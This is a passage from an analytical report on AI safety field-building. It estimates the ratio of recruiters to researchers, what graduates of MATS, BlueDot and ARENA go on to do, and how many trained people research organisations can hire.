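Correcting other omissions would lower the ratio. Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship now supports more than 100 student organisers a semester, up from 15. If each spends ten hours a week on a university group, that's about 25 FTEs of field-building, and the ratio falls from eight to just under seven. Counting the groups that Pathfinder doesn't reach would lower it further. Volunteers at one-off events would change it much less. Fifteen local groups hosted Apart's biggest hackathon, and even if each had put in three person-weeks, the total would be less than one FTE.

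Mentors' time lowers the ratio too. If each of the 2,000 fellows gets two hours of a mentor's time a week for twelve weeks, that is 48,000 hours, or about 27 FTEs. Counting those hours as field-building instead of research would lower the ratio from eight to about 6.5. As in the last section's example, this overstates the research time lost, since some supervision produces research.

No comparably detailed count for 2026 seems to have appeared, so we have to guess how the year's growth has changed the ratio. BlueDot and Kairos went from ten people between them to 32. With those increases and the 45 people at MATS, the 123 field-builders become 170. If technical work grew by 21% and non-technical work by 30%, as McAleese's trends suggest, the 1,000 researchers become about 1,250. The ratio would then be a little over seven, somewhat lower than before. If BlueDot and Kairos reach their targets,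 they'll have 68 staff between them, and direct work will have to grow quickly to keep up.

### Money and grantmakers

Headcounts probably understate how much the field spends on field-building. Bergal's team, which has a third of Coefficient's AI grantmakers, gave away over $150 million in 2025. The money is also concentrated. Kairos has received $50 million from Coefficient for two years, or about $25 million a year, about a sixth of what Bergal's team gave away in 2025.

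Bergal gives no total for Coefficient's technical research grants, which would be the obvious comparison. We can't infer the capacity-building team's share of the money from its share of the staff, because a grantmaker can approve a large grant about as quickly as a small one. In 2021 Bergal split her time between technical and capacity-building grants, and moved to capacity-building because she thought that team was several times more impactful, perhaps ten times. She now thinks the opportunities in technical grantmaking look significantly better than they did then, though she still considers capacity-building massively underrated.

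If a researcher costs $200,000 a year including overheads, the 1,000 people doing direct work cost roughly $200 million. Coefficient's field-building grants alone equal three-quarters of that, even though field-builders are only about an eighth of the field. Field-building takes an even larger share of philanthropic spending, because AI companies and governments employ and pay about a quarter of the 1,000.

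This doesn't mean recruiters earn six times as much as researchers, because some field-building money goes to trainees who do research and to office space that researchers use. BlueDot Impact, for example, has raised $71 million and has given out $12.6 million in grants to people changing careers or starting projects. Field-building also looks expensive because much of the money is spent on people who never enter the field, as with any open course. But a donor to AI safety who assumes that one dollar in eight goes to field-building is probably underestimating the share by a wide margin.

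The number of grantmakers has little effect on the ratio. Julian Hazell, who used to work at Coefficient, estimates that there are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. Even if there are 60 and a third of them fund field-building, that adds only nine to the 11 already counted. The others fund research and policy, so they are neither field-builders nor researchers.

### How many would be too many?

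A post on the Effective Altruism Forum about university groups considered a much more extreme ratio. Many groups were thinking of devoting their whole programme to AI safety, and the writer objected that fewer than one in a hundred members would be able to get a job in the field. The writer allowed that AI alignment might be valuable enough to justify ten or even a hundred recruiters for each safety engineering vacancy. But hiring rounds at Anthropic and Redwood already drew about a hundred applicants per place, most of them unqualified, and the writer couldn't see why non-technical recruiters would solve that.

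That post compares the number of recruiters with the number of vacancies, not with the number of people already employed. Suppose the number of people doing direct work, currently 1,000, grows by 25% a year and a tenth of them leave each year. Employers then have to fill 350 jobs a year, so there is about one field-builder for every three vacancies, given 123 field-builders. The field is far from having ten recruiters per vacancy, which would mean 3,500 recruiters, more than three times the number of people doing direct work. A hundred per vacancy would mean 35,000.

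We can also ask at what point field-builders would add more research by doing it themselves. If a tenth of researchers leave each year, the average hire stays for ten years. With three vacancies a year per field-builder, each year of field-building corresponds to about 30 years of research by new hires. Most of those hires would have joined anyway, but if even one in thirty joined only because of field-builders, field-building would add as much research as the field-builders could do themselves, assuming equal ability. With ten field-builders per vacancy, each year of field-building corresponds to only one year of research, so every hire would have to be due to field-builders. With a hundred per vacancy, field-building would add less research than the field-builders could do themselves, even if every hire were due to them.

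On this arithmetic, the present ratio leaves plenty of room for more field-builders. But the ratio is an average, and the case for another hire depends on how much that person would add. Kairos ran programmes for hundreds of people with a staff of three. It now has four times as many staff, and unless it brings roughly four times as many people into direct work, its new employees are adding less on average than the first three did.

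## What do graduates of the training programmes do next?

A headcount leaves out everyone who trained for AI safety and then went elsewhere. We have to follow graduates instead, and estimate the share who become field-builders (*f* in the model) and the share who go into direct work (*a*). The training programmes publish neither figure. They usually report how many graduates work "in AI safety", which includes both a researcher at Redwood and an events manager at Constellation.

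### MATS

MATS wrote in the advertisement for its summer 2026 fellowship that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. It counted 446 fellows over four years, so that would be roughly 357 people in the field and 45 founders. None of the six start-ups it names, including Apollo Research, is a training programme. But MATS didn't explain how it counted, and the 80% presumably includes alumni who now work for MATS.

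MATS's survey of alumni in the third quarter of 2025 should give a finer breakdown. The results appear in an unsigned online analysis of MATS's admissions, dated 10 May 2026. The analysis uses application records and mentors' ratings of their fellows, which only MATS would hold, and ends with advice on selecting the autumn 2026 cohort. It looks like an internal study, so this report treats it as the work of MATS (2026).

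The survey had 123 respondents, a little over a quarter of the 446 fellows, and MATS analysed the 106 whose cohorts had application data. MATS sorted their employers into AI safety organisations, frontier AI companies, government and academia. It had no category for field-building, so we can't calculate *f* from the survey.

The categories it does have are hard to trust. In the text, 50–80% or more of respondents work at AI safety organisations, but in the table the figure is 83–100%, depending on the cohort. The table also has 101 of the 106 respondents at AI safety organisations and 86 at frontier companies, so at least 81 people would have to be at both. Someone on Anthropic's safety team might reasonably be counted in both, but McAleese found only about 90 technical safety staff across all the big AI companies, and it's hard to believe that nearly as many answered one alumni survey. Most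 likely there was a mistake in coding the answers.

MATS warns that the results are best read as an upper bound, because answering was voluntary and engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. The effect could be large. If 90% of respondents work in AI safety but only half of non-respondents do, the true share is about 61%.

The survey is more useful on what alumni think they gained. The most common answer was research or technical skill (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). Better skills add to the research that gets done, whereas a stronger CV mostly helps one applicant beat another to the same post. If posts are scarce, MATS helps its fellows partly at the expense of people who didn't get into the programme.

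An older MATS report covers fewer people but has better categories. It looks back at the extension phase of a 2024 programme, when 36 scholars continued their research after the main fellowship. It reports that 61% were working full time on AI safety within five months and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. As of December 2024, 33% were doing independent research, 22% were taking PhDs, 6% worked at technical safety organisations, 6% were building skills in industry outside AI safety, and 17% had not found a job.

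If those percentages refer to all 36 scholars, only two had joined a technical safety organisation, while twelve were independent and six were unemployed. About six others fall outside the five categories. Even if all of them had gone to work for training programmes, *f* would have been about 17%.

Independent research is the category that matters most for *a*. MATS lists it as one of the outcomes the programme aims for, alongside joining an existing organisation and founding a new one. It can mean a year's grant and a steady output of papers, but also a gap between job applications, or a grant that pays for two days of research a week and three of organising a course. During the extension, 75% of the 2024 scholars published something, if only a blog post or some code, and more than half of those had work accepted at a conference. These figures don't show what the twelve who went into independent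 research did after the programme. The share of scholars who went into direct work, counting the PhDs, is 28% without those twelve and 61% with them.

### Earlier in the pipeline

Many people start with BlueDot's courses. According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, 123 graduates of that year's course now work roughly full time on AI safety, up from 18 when the course began. That is 37% of the cohort, which implies about 330 people in total.

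BlueDot thinks that 20 of the 105 newcomers would not be in the field without the course, and that the other 85 entered sooner because of it. It estimated this by comparing the plans people had in 2022 with their answers to a survey in 2024. By that estimate, the course brought about 6% of its students into the field. The 20 are also about a sixth of the 123 alumni working in AI safety, which gives some support to the 80,000 Hours calculation that credited BlueDot with a tenth of those alumni's careers. But the 2022 students may have been unusually committed, since they found a course on AI alignment before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

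BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of graduates of its more recent courses land "impactful roles" within six months. This broad phrase very probably includes field-building, since BlueDot Impact has also published an essay, "If you are awesome at technical work, do talent", in which Chris Strahle urges good engineers to become field-builders.

ARENA, the engineering bootcamp, taught 29 people in London in January and February 2026 and surveyed them before the first day and on the last. ARENA reports that their confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10. On the last day, four were in hiring processes for technical safety jobs, 24 were applying or planned to, and one was working on alignment part time and didn't intend to go full time. Almost everyone wanted to do direct work, which suggests a low *f*. But the survey doesn't show how many will get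 research jobs, and the same report describes the job market as highly competitive.

SPAR and the university groups seem to have published no comparable counts. The closest thing is 80,000 Hours' claim that most participants in Pathfinder, the Kairos fellowship for student organisers, went into research. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists some places its 2025 alumni went, including Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, but a list of the best-known destinations doesn't show how common they are. GovAI also plans to adapt its programmes to support careers outside research and policy, so its *a* may fall for reasons other than failure.

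Most of the gap between MATS's 80% and BlueDot's 37% probably comes from selection. MATS chooses from people who have often done a course already, and its co-director, Ryan Kidd, advises applicants to take a BlueDot course first. People who lose interest after an introductory course are not counted in MATS's figures, so MATS would have a higher *a* even if it taught nothing.

### How high could *f* be?

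The programmes don't report *f*, but the number of field-builders, about 120 by the fairer count in the last section, limits how high it can be. If all 120 were MATS alumni, which is certainly false, they would be 27% of MATS's 446 fellows, and 53% of fellows would be in direct work. If a quarter of the 120 were, *f* would be about 7% and *a* about 73%, or more than ten people in direct work for each field-builder.

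We can do the same for everyone BlueDot has reached. 80,000 Hours puts that at more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom are in full-time AI safety roles.

| Programme | Field-builders (*f*) | Direct work (*a*) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, all alumni | up to 27% | 53–80% | about 20% |
| MATS, 2024 extension | up to 17% | 28–78% | 22–56% |
| BlueDot, 2022 course | unknown | up to 37% | 63% |
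| BlueDot, everyone reached | up to 2% | 13–14% | about 86% |
| ARENA, SPAR, student groups | unknown | unknown | unknown |

These limits are only as reliable as the headcount, and using its highest figure, 256, makes the limit for MATS too loose to be useful. But for MATS to have produced as many field-builders as researchers, about 178 of its alumni would have to be field-builders, which is more than the fairer count of the whole profession and 70% of the highest one. BlueDot would need nearly 500, almost twice the highest count. On these figures, the literal claim that programmes *mainly* produce more recruiters is false for the two programmes that publish enough data to test it.

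The last column is more worrying because most people who take a BlueDot course end up in neither group, although many presumably only wanted to learn something. If an early-stage programme has a problem, it is much more likely to be the number of people in neither group than the number who become recruiters.

*f* may not stay low. A commenter under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* says a lot of effort is now going into finding policy researchers, operations staff, generalists, middle managers, communications people and recruiters. Programmes that look for recruiters will presumably produce more of them.

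### Nine careers

Bergal's post includes the stories of nine people whose work she admires. Four of them work in research or lead a research organisation: Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind, Marius Hobbhahn at Apollo, Adam Kaufman at Redwood and Gabriel Wu at OpenAI. Of the other five, Max Nadeau and Catherine Brewer make grants at Coefficient, Rachel Weinberg founded The Curve, Aric Floyd presents videos about AI, and Ryan Kidd is at MATS.

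Four of the nine are researchers, three are field-builders and two are grantmakers. Nadeau works on technical grants and Brewer on governance grants, so neither is a field-builder in the sense used here, though a critic could count them as such and make the score five to four against research. Neither count is an estimate of *f*, because Bergal says that she partly cherry-picked the nine, two of them are her colleagues, and all nine found work in the field. The stories are more useful for showing how people move between research and field-building.

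Kidd was an organiser long before he was a trainee. According to his Effective Altruism Forum profile, he ran the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland from 2017 to 2021, and he told the podcast Into AI Safety that he had also held leadership roles in the Scouts. He went from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter, and then, after reading Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, to AI. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution, he recalled that the MATS pilot had no open applications. About five people did the research phase, and they were nominated from the first run of the introductory course that later became BlueDot's.

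Kidd trained at MATS under the researcher John Wentworth. While still a trainee, he sent in ideas for improving the programme, and he joined the organisers right after it ended. One of the founders, Oliver Zhang, then left to co-found the Center for AI Safety. The other, Victor Warlop, left soon after, and Kidd and Christian Smith took over. Kidd had never managed people professionally before. He says that he scaled MATS up and that it has doubled in size every year.

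When Bergal asked Kidd what had mattered most, he put the university group first, partly because it gave him experience of field-building. He put the MATS research phase last of seven influences, and valued it for the time to think and read, which he says was crucial to expanding MATS. So a programme meant to train researchers mostly prepared him to be a director. That would be a loss if he had been an exceptional researcher. But if he deserves the credit for even one in a hundred of the 357 alumni MATS counts in the field, he has added three or four careers to it in exchange for his own research career.

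Gabriel Wu's path went the other way. Someone gave him *The Precipice* when he arrived at Harvard. The university had no AI safety team yet, but seven to ten people met weekly in a dining hall to discuss existential risk, and he joined them. He went to a long workshop in California, and the next winter he did REMIX, an interpretability bootcamp that introduced him to the people around Constellation. He then applied for a summer internship at Redwood. He became director of the Harvard AI Safety Team, which had formed by then, only after the older students graduated. Later he worked with the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, and applied to AI companies, and several people eventually persuaded him to join OpenAI.

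Wu gives much of the credit to the students who ran the group before him. They picked him out, reminded him to apply for things, and made sure he "didn't get lost along the way". He was already learning to do research before he took over from them as recruiter. He held that job for a while as a student and became a researcher.

Any estimate of *f* depends on when people are surveyed. A survey of students who ran AI safety or effective altruism groups would have put Kidd and Wu in the same category, and so would a survey of people who had started research training. Nadeau would have been just as hard to classify. He taught at Redwood's bootcamp after three weeks of learning the material, then became an intern there, and is now a grantmaker.

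### Counting one success several times

Kidd's career also shows how several programmes can count the same person. The Queensland group, the introductory course, MATS and Icecone, a 2022 workshop on AI risk that he says brought him over from Australia, could each truthfully list him as a success. This makes it risky to add up alumni figures. BlueDot's nearly 1,000 people and MATS's 357 total more than 1,300, but some people are surely in both groups. Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact estimates that something like two to three thousand people work full time to make AI go well, so on his figures BlueDot's alumni alone would be a third to a half of them.

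Programmes can also count entry to the next programme as a success. Kidd recommends that applicants build their CVs through other fellowships and bootcamps, such as ERA, SPAR and ARENA, before or alongside applying to MATS. About three-quarters of MATS fellows then continue into its own extension of six to twelve months. Someone could take a BlueDot course, do a SPAR project, attend ARENA, finish MATS and spend a year on the extension, giving five programmes a success to report without ever holding a research job. This needn't be a waste, because fellows do real research, but a funder who saw only the five reports would overestimate what had been achieved.

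Job titles cause a similar problem. Kidd calls people who help researchers get more done "amplifiers", and he puts MATS's research managers in the same class as technical programme managers at AI companies. That grouping may be sensible for hiring, but an alumni survey with "amplifier" as an option would mix people who run fellowships with people who run research teams, and the pyramid objection depends on the difference between them.

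### What a proper study would record

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, by an evaluation specialist new to the field, audits 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, SPAR, Pathfinder and BlueDot. It acknowledges that when time is short, evaluating can take time away from building. But some studies can use people who have already graduated, so they would be cheap and slow nobody down. It argues that a field that pays for training on this scale without knowing whether it works is "moving blind".

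It's hard to find outside evaluators for a field this small. AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks, commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Arb Research. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote it, disclosed that both of Arb's directors, including Yagudin, were alumni of the camp. They also disclosed that they had invited the camp's organisers to comment before publication. The disclosure helps, but the assessment is less independent than would be ideal.

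To measure *f* and *a*, a study should start from the full list of people a programme admitted, including those who don't reply, and record "unknown" separately from "not in AI safety". It should record each person's main task as well as their employer, since a MATS alumnus at Redwood could be doing experiments or running events. For independent researchers, it should ask how they support themselves and what they have produced. It should also list the other programmes each person attended, to avoid counting anyone twice. Because people like Wu change roles, it should check at fixed intervals, perhaps after six months, two years and four years.

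It is harder to tell what a programme caused, because the people it selects might have done well anyway. MATS could start by using its admissions records to compare people who received offers with people who stayed on the waiting list. For summer 2026 it made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on the waiting list. In its analysis of three earlier cohorts, application data explained only 8–34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Selection is therefore fairly noisy, and people just above and just below the cutoff are probably similar. If 80% of those with offers and 60% of those who stayed on the waiting list were in AI safety two years later, the gap would be too large to put down to chance. Confirming a ten-point gap would take several cohorts. Some people on the waiting list will join other fellowships, so the comparison would show how much MATS adds over the next best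 option, which is what a funder should want to know.

The first part of this work, finding out what graduates do now, would cost very little. One person could look up all 446 MATS fellows in about two weeks, at ten minutes each.

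## How many trained people can research organisations take on?

Some people in the pipeline want a job in the field and can't get one. The field's absorptive capacity limits how many of them it could use. This capacity is the number of new people that research organisations can hire, supervise and use well in a given period. If programmes train people faster than organisations can absorb them, the share who reach direct work (*a* in the model) falls.

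### What an employer needs before hiring

The first limit on hiring is money. At $200,000 a year per researcher, ten more hires cost $2 million a year, and a small organisation has to persuade a funder to keep paying. People in the field disagree about how much this matters now. According to MATS's *Founding and Field-Building*, a page about a new fellowship track, funding is growing faster than organisations' capacity to use it. But a commenter on Ryan Kidd's November 2025 post *AI safety undervalues founders* says AI safety is short of funding and asks why the field should spend scarce money training people for rich AI companies.

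Someone also has to supervise the new hire, and supervisors take years to train. Suppose a field has 100 supervisors with three junior researchers each. Every year a quarter of the juniors finish their training and a third of those become supervisors, while ten of the old supervisors leave. Next year there are 115 supervisors, who can take 345 juniors. The 225 juniors still in training fill most of those places, leaving 120 for newcomers, whether 200 people apply or 20,000. If half the juniors finished each year instead of a quarter, there would be 270 places. The figures are invented, but they show why a field that is short of supervisors can take on many more people by training juniors faster, but not by attracting more applicants.

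A junior researcher also needs a project that someone else has thought through, with a question worth answering and a first experiment to run. Kidd thinks there are plenty of these projects and lists research agendas that could absorb many more people, such as AI control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they try to) and interpretability. One of his critics replies that people tend to switch from the hard problem to an easier one that turns out to be useless. If so, a supervisor can always find work for a junior, but some of it won't be worth funding.

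Employers also risk making a bad hire. Suppose a good hire is worth 1 to an employer and a bad one is worth −2, because a senior researcher loses months correcting the work and eventually dismissing the person. If *p* is the chance that a candidate is good, hiring is worthwhile only when *p* − 2(1 − *p*) is above zero, so *p* must exceed two-thirds. An employer who is 60% sure of a candidate should turn her down, although she would probably have been good. If a trusted colleague's reference raises the 60% to 80%, the employer should hire her. This is how employers can complain of a shortage of candidates while hundreds of capable people say they can't find jobs.

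An employer also loses out when a post stays empty. If it loses half as much as it would gain from a good hire, the threshold drops from two-thirds to one-half. The interviewers mentioned in the first section, who spoke to mid-career professionals trying to enter the field, think employers neglect this loss. They heard of one organisation that received 670 applications for a single job, and of others that would rather keep a post open than risk hiring the wrong person.

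### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He concluded that the main bottleneck is a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. Even with enough money, a senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops. Employers therefore look for people who need little guidance, usually experienced researchers who can choose their own problems. Because a bad hire would do serious harm, they give more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to the word of a colleague whose standards they know, than to credentials, interviews or even publications.

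MATS has an interest in this conclusion, since its fellowships supply that kind of reference. Teichman also describes his findings as impressions from interviews rather than a quantitative study, and he spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work. But other evidence points the same way. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, managers in research, policy and communications said they struggled to find people who could lead work independently and start without much help. In *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, one person's tally of vacancies from employers' own hiring systems, only 11 of 69 roles name a minimum amount of experience, but the median minimum among those is four years.

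Supervision isn't the limit everywhere. Teichman found that some large organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount rules stopped them. AI companies also tend to give their own engineers the jobs that turn safety research into working products, so graduates of outside fellowships have little chance of getting them.

Beginners may soon find it harder to get hired. Interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI systems take over more of it. Experienced engineers get more out of AI coding tools because they notice when generated code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it. So automation might let supervisors work without juniors rather than supervise more of them.

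The interviewees proposed six changes to training. Some wanted to watch candidates for longer, because three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let programmes screen four or five times as many people. Interviewees also wanted mentors to write evaluations in a standard form, covering qualities such as research taste and execution speed. They wanted technical fellows to practise on the kind of large shared codebases they would meet in a company, and policy fellows to work inside congressional offices, agencies or think tanks instead of on isolated projects. They also wanted researchers to learn more about the field as a whole, including forecasting and the economics of computing power.

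The trials and evaluations would make employers more confident in candidates, so more of the people at 60% would get jobs. Practice with codebases and placements in government would reduce how much supervision newcomers need. But none of the six directly adds a supervisor. Teichman recognises this in his conclusion and prioritises developing people who can eventually mentor others.

### Applications and places

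Kidd wrote in his November 2025 post that applications from would-be fellows at MATS were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year and applications from would-be mentors by 2.2, but "deployed research talent", the number of people doing the research, was growing by only 1.25.

If applications grow by a factor of 1.8 a year and the number of researchers by 1.25, then over three years applications rise 5.8-fold and the number of researchers about doubles. If new posts grow in step with the number of researchers, applications per post roughly triple. This result depends heavily on the growth rate for applications, which differs widely between sources. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports a roughly twentyfold rise in MATS applications over three years, or a factor of about 2.7 a year. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts completed applications,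 which rose from 1,184 in summer 2024 to 1,454 in summer 2025 and 2,210 in summer 2026, or a factor of about 1.37 a year.

| Source | Growth in applications per year | Applications after three years | Applicants per post after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.7 times | 20 times | 10 times |
| Kidd | 1.8 times | 5.8 times | 3 times |
| MATS, completed applications | 1.37 times | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |

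The first rate probably reflects a very small starting point, and Kidd may have counted unfinished applications. Competition is increasing on all three estimates, but only slowly on the one with the best data.

Whichever rate is right, the number of applications is not the number of graduates. An applicant may never have taken a course and may apply to several programmes at once, and MATS says its form takes only an hour or two. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 567 of the summer 2026 applicants, about a quarter, had applied before. Mentors put 15% of them on their ranked lists, against 6% of first-timers, so nearly half of the people on those lists were returning. A rejection therefore only delays some people, but one person who keeps applying can appear in the figures for three or four rounds.

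MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of people who started an application and about 7% of those who completed every stage. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives 126 offers for 2,203 applications in summer 2026, or 5.7%. These appear to be completed applications, so the rate has probably fallen from about 7%.

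Greater selectivity hasn't obviously produced better fellows. Under Kidd's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, said it was obvious to him that the median participant had got worse over the last few cohorts. Kidd replied that mentors' ratings and other measures of technical ability had consistently risen. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* shows average ratings staying between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from summer 2024 to winter 2026, which supports neither claim. Mentors change from cohort to cohort and may mark by different standards, so the quality of fellows could have changed even though the average rating didn't. The ratings also don't measure Habryka's main worry, whether fellows understand and care about catastrophic risk.

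The figures for mentors are harder to reconcile with Teichman's interviews. In the early days of MATS, one of its organisers reportedly said that only about fifteen people could do this kind of mentoring. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026, and it had about 100 mentors for the 120 fellows of summer 2026. It is odd that MATS turns so many away if supervisors are the bottleneck. This must be partly because mentoring a fellow for twelve weeks is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years, and MATS pays the fellow. MATS may also reject people who would supervise badly. Still, some researchers who want to supervise probably can't because they have no money for a post, which would make salaries a bigger obstacle than the interviews suggest.

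### Fellows per vacancy

The number of fellows per vacancy is more relevant to the pyramid objection than the number of applications. The earlier estimates of 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and 350 vacancies a year in direct work imply nearly six fellows per vacancy. MATS now plans three fellowships a year, and if each were as large as the summer 2026 one, MATS alone could fill all 350 vacancies.

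Job advertisements are more encouraging. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports that the 80,000 Hours job board carried an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, though the number stopped rising during 2024. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers the same board from March 2023 to March 2026. If both count the same kinds of job, the board must have carried about 125 a month after the start of 2025, or 1,500 a year, which would mean only 1.3 fellows per vacancy.

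The board includes security work, government posts and senior jobs that few fellows could get, and employers sometimes advertise the same job twice, but it misses jobs that organisations fill without advertising. Some fellows aren't looking for work because they are returning to a PhD or starting another fellowship. A reasonable guess is that two to four fellows finish for each job they could plausibly do, and they also compete with experienced people from outside. The board's monthly average since the start of 2025 is only about a fifth higher than in 2024, which is close to Kidd's 1.25 and well below his growth rate for applications.

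### Kidd's answer in 2023

In 2023, critics were already accusing programmes of producing more aspiring researchers than there were jobs. Kidd, answering for MATS, called this a real concern and made four points. Three alumni had created jobs by starting teams that hired others: Leap Labs, Apollo Research and one at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). More organisations and funders would enter the field as interest in AI grew. Two months was often too short to recognise a promising researcher, so MATS offered a four-month extension. Alumni who returned to academia or industry still counted as successes if they did more work relevant to alignment or gained skills for a later job in the field.

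The point about founders has held up best. By spring 2026, MATS counted more than 30 initiatives founded by its 527 alumni. It lists Apollo and Leap Labs among the start-ups, and Hobbhahn says Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without the programme. MATS doesn't say how many people the initiatives employ. Thirty initiatives with ten jobs each would provide 300 jobs, a large number next to 527 alumni, but with three each they would provide only 90. Some may also be courses or fellowships, which would add jobs but support the version of the pyramid objection that says recruiters mainly produce more recruiters.

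Kidd was right that the field would grow, but by his later figures it is growing more slowly than applications. Most fellows now take the extension, which has become longer and can delay their job search by up to a year. The point about academia and industry is almost impossible to test, because nearly any technical job teaches something that might be useful in AI safety later.

The charge looks weak for MATS alumni, since most of them work in AI safety or security. But Kidd's answer doesn't cover people who never get into MATS, and 2,077 applicants finished the summer 2026 round without an offer.

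### Between courses and jobs

The field-builder who described BlueDot graduates stuck after their course also recalls people who finished MATS and didn't know what to do next. This is one person's recollection, and the MATS cases are about three years old.

A commenter under *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* says that when 300 to 500 people apply for a job, the employer can choose the best, and others who are nearly as good get nothing. Eventually, the commenter says, some of them give up and find work in another field because they need the money. In a later round, the interviewers mentioned earlier spoke to 18 experienced professionals, seven of whom no longer thought it sustainable to keep trying. Most had put hundreds of hours into courses, applications and conferences.

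MacKinlay (2025), in *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, asks whether it's wise to encourage people to take this gamble. He imagines Alice, a software engineer in her thirties who donates a tenth of her income and has saved enough for six months of job-hunting. Let *c* be what a year of searching costs her, *n* the number of jobs she applies for in a year, *p* her chance of getting each one, and *G* the total value she places on getting one. Searching is worthwhile if *npG* > *c*. Suppose a year of searching costs her $100,000, she applies for twenty jobs a year, and a job is worth $500,000 to her. She then breaks even with a 1% chance per application. At that rate she would have about a 10% chance of finding a job in six months, so searching could be sensible even though she would probably fail.

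It may not make sense for the field to have many people like Alice, though. If she gets a job, she contributes only the difference between her work and that of the person who would otherwise have been hired. Suppose there are ten jobs, employers always choose the ten best applicants, and ability follows an exponential distribution, in which exceptional people are rare. Raising the number of applicants from 100 to 200 then adds about as much as seven average applicants would contribute in the job. Raising it from 200 to 400 adds the same again, but leads to 200 more failed attempts, compared with 100 for the first increase. If each failed attempt reduces a person's other contributions, mainly donations, by 5% of what an average applicant would contribute in the job, the first increase is worth making (a gain of 6.9 against a loss of 5) and the second is not (6.9 against 10).

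If a few people are many times better than everyone else, a much larger pool is worth having because it's more likely to contain one of them. In MacKinlay's main example of this kind, the best number of applicants is about 11,600, but people would keep applying until there were over 178,000. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody knows which distribution is more realistic. The model also assumes that employers judge applicants perfectly and spend nothing on doing so, both of which make a large pool look better than it is. The cost to the field comes mainly from donations that people stop making, so a student who donates nothing costs the field little by trying. MacKinlay says the problem is less severe for people early in their careers.

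His argument is most persuasive about incentives. Organisations that encourage people to apply don't face the consequences when applicants fail, so they have little reason to find out how often that happens. He recommends that employers and advisers publish success rates, and that people apply for career-transition grants as a low-stakes test before they quit their jobs.

### What the large companies can absorb

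Habryka doesn't think the field is short of places. Replying to Kidd, he said that anyone who just wants to scale AI safety should work at an organisation like Anthropic or DeepMind, because they can "consume tons of talent". But he thinks the results would be quite bad at many of these organisations. In his view, safety researchers at the leading companies have faced pressure to understate how hard and dangerous the problem is, and this has enormously set back the field's progress in producing evidence about it.

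Habryka's other worry is about the people who don't get in. Kidd argued that programmes can attract large numbers and then apply high standards to grants and fellowships. Habryka replied that people who feel entitled to the field's resources will work against the filters, by learning to look like good candidates or by pressing for lower standards. Kidd said he hadn't felt much of that pressure from rejected applicants, and that MATS had raised its standards every year. But this doesn't rule out imitation, since applicants who have learned to look like good candidates don't complain.

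Teichman's interviews give some reason to doubt that the companies can take so many, at least in safety jobs, because of the headcount rules and the preference for internal candidates. McAleese found only about 90 technical safety researchers at four of the companies in 2025. The companies could certainly afford to hire more. Whether that would be good is disputed, and hiring figures can't resolve the question. Kidd thinks Anthropic's safety work is valuable and would like more people to do it. He estimates that only about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at the leading companies.

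A commenter who helped with recruitment workshops for MIRI between 2018 and 2020 gave an example of how recruitment can go wrong. The participant he most obviously influenced arrived with little interest in AI safety and left intending to work on it, but a few months later took a job on capabilities at OpenAI and has been there ever since. The commenter thinks the workshops were probably good overall, but his example shows that a large company can absorb a recruit without the field gaining anything.

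### Do blocked trainees become recruiters?

As discussed in the first section, a trainee who can't find a research post may take a job at a training programme instead. The programme would have good reason to hire her, because its staff have often watched her work for months and so have the kind of direct evidence that research employers want. Running a reading group or managing a programme also needs less senior supervision than a first research project.

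There is very little direct evidence that this happens often. Kidd is a doubtful case because, although two research institutes had turned him down, he was already an experienced organiser. Among the 18 experienced professionals, five had started their own projects after months of applications, and three more were considering it. Some had registered organisations or launched consultancies. This fits the pattern, but the interviewers don't say how many of the projects recruit or train people for AI safety.

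Habryka complains that almost nobody on the MATS staff is a great researcher or even tries to do research. Even if he's right, they may not have failed to become researchers, since people also choose to run training programmes because they are good at it. To find out, you would have to ask the staff of MATS, BlueDot and Kairos whether they applied for research jobs first, and whether they would have taken one.

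Even if all of them say yes, field-building can employ only a small part of the queue. By the last estimate, growth at these three organisations added about 47 field-builders to the earlier count. If all 47 had come from the applicants who got no offer in the summer 2026 round at MATS, they would make up about 2% of that group. So the drift into field-building could supply nearly all of the field's new recruiters and still hardly shorten the queue.

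## Are field-builders scarcer than researchers?

Leaders of the organisations that run AI safety courses and fellowships say hiring is very hard, which suggests that trainees who couldn't find research posts aren't moving into field-building in large numbers. These leaders think the field has the opposite problem to a pyramid scheme, because most people who enter it want to do research and few want to run programmes, manage researchers or start organisations.

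### The case that organisers are missing

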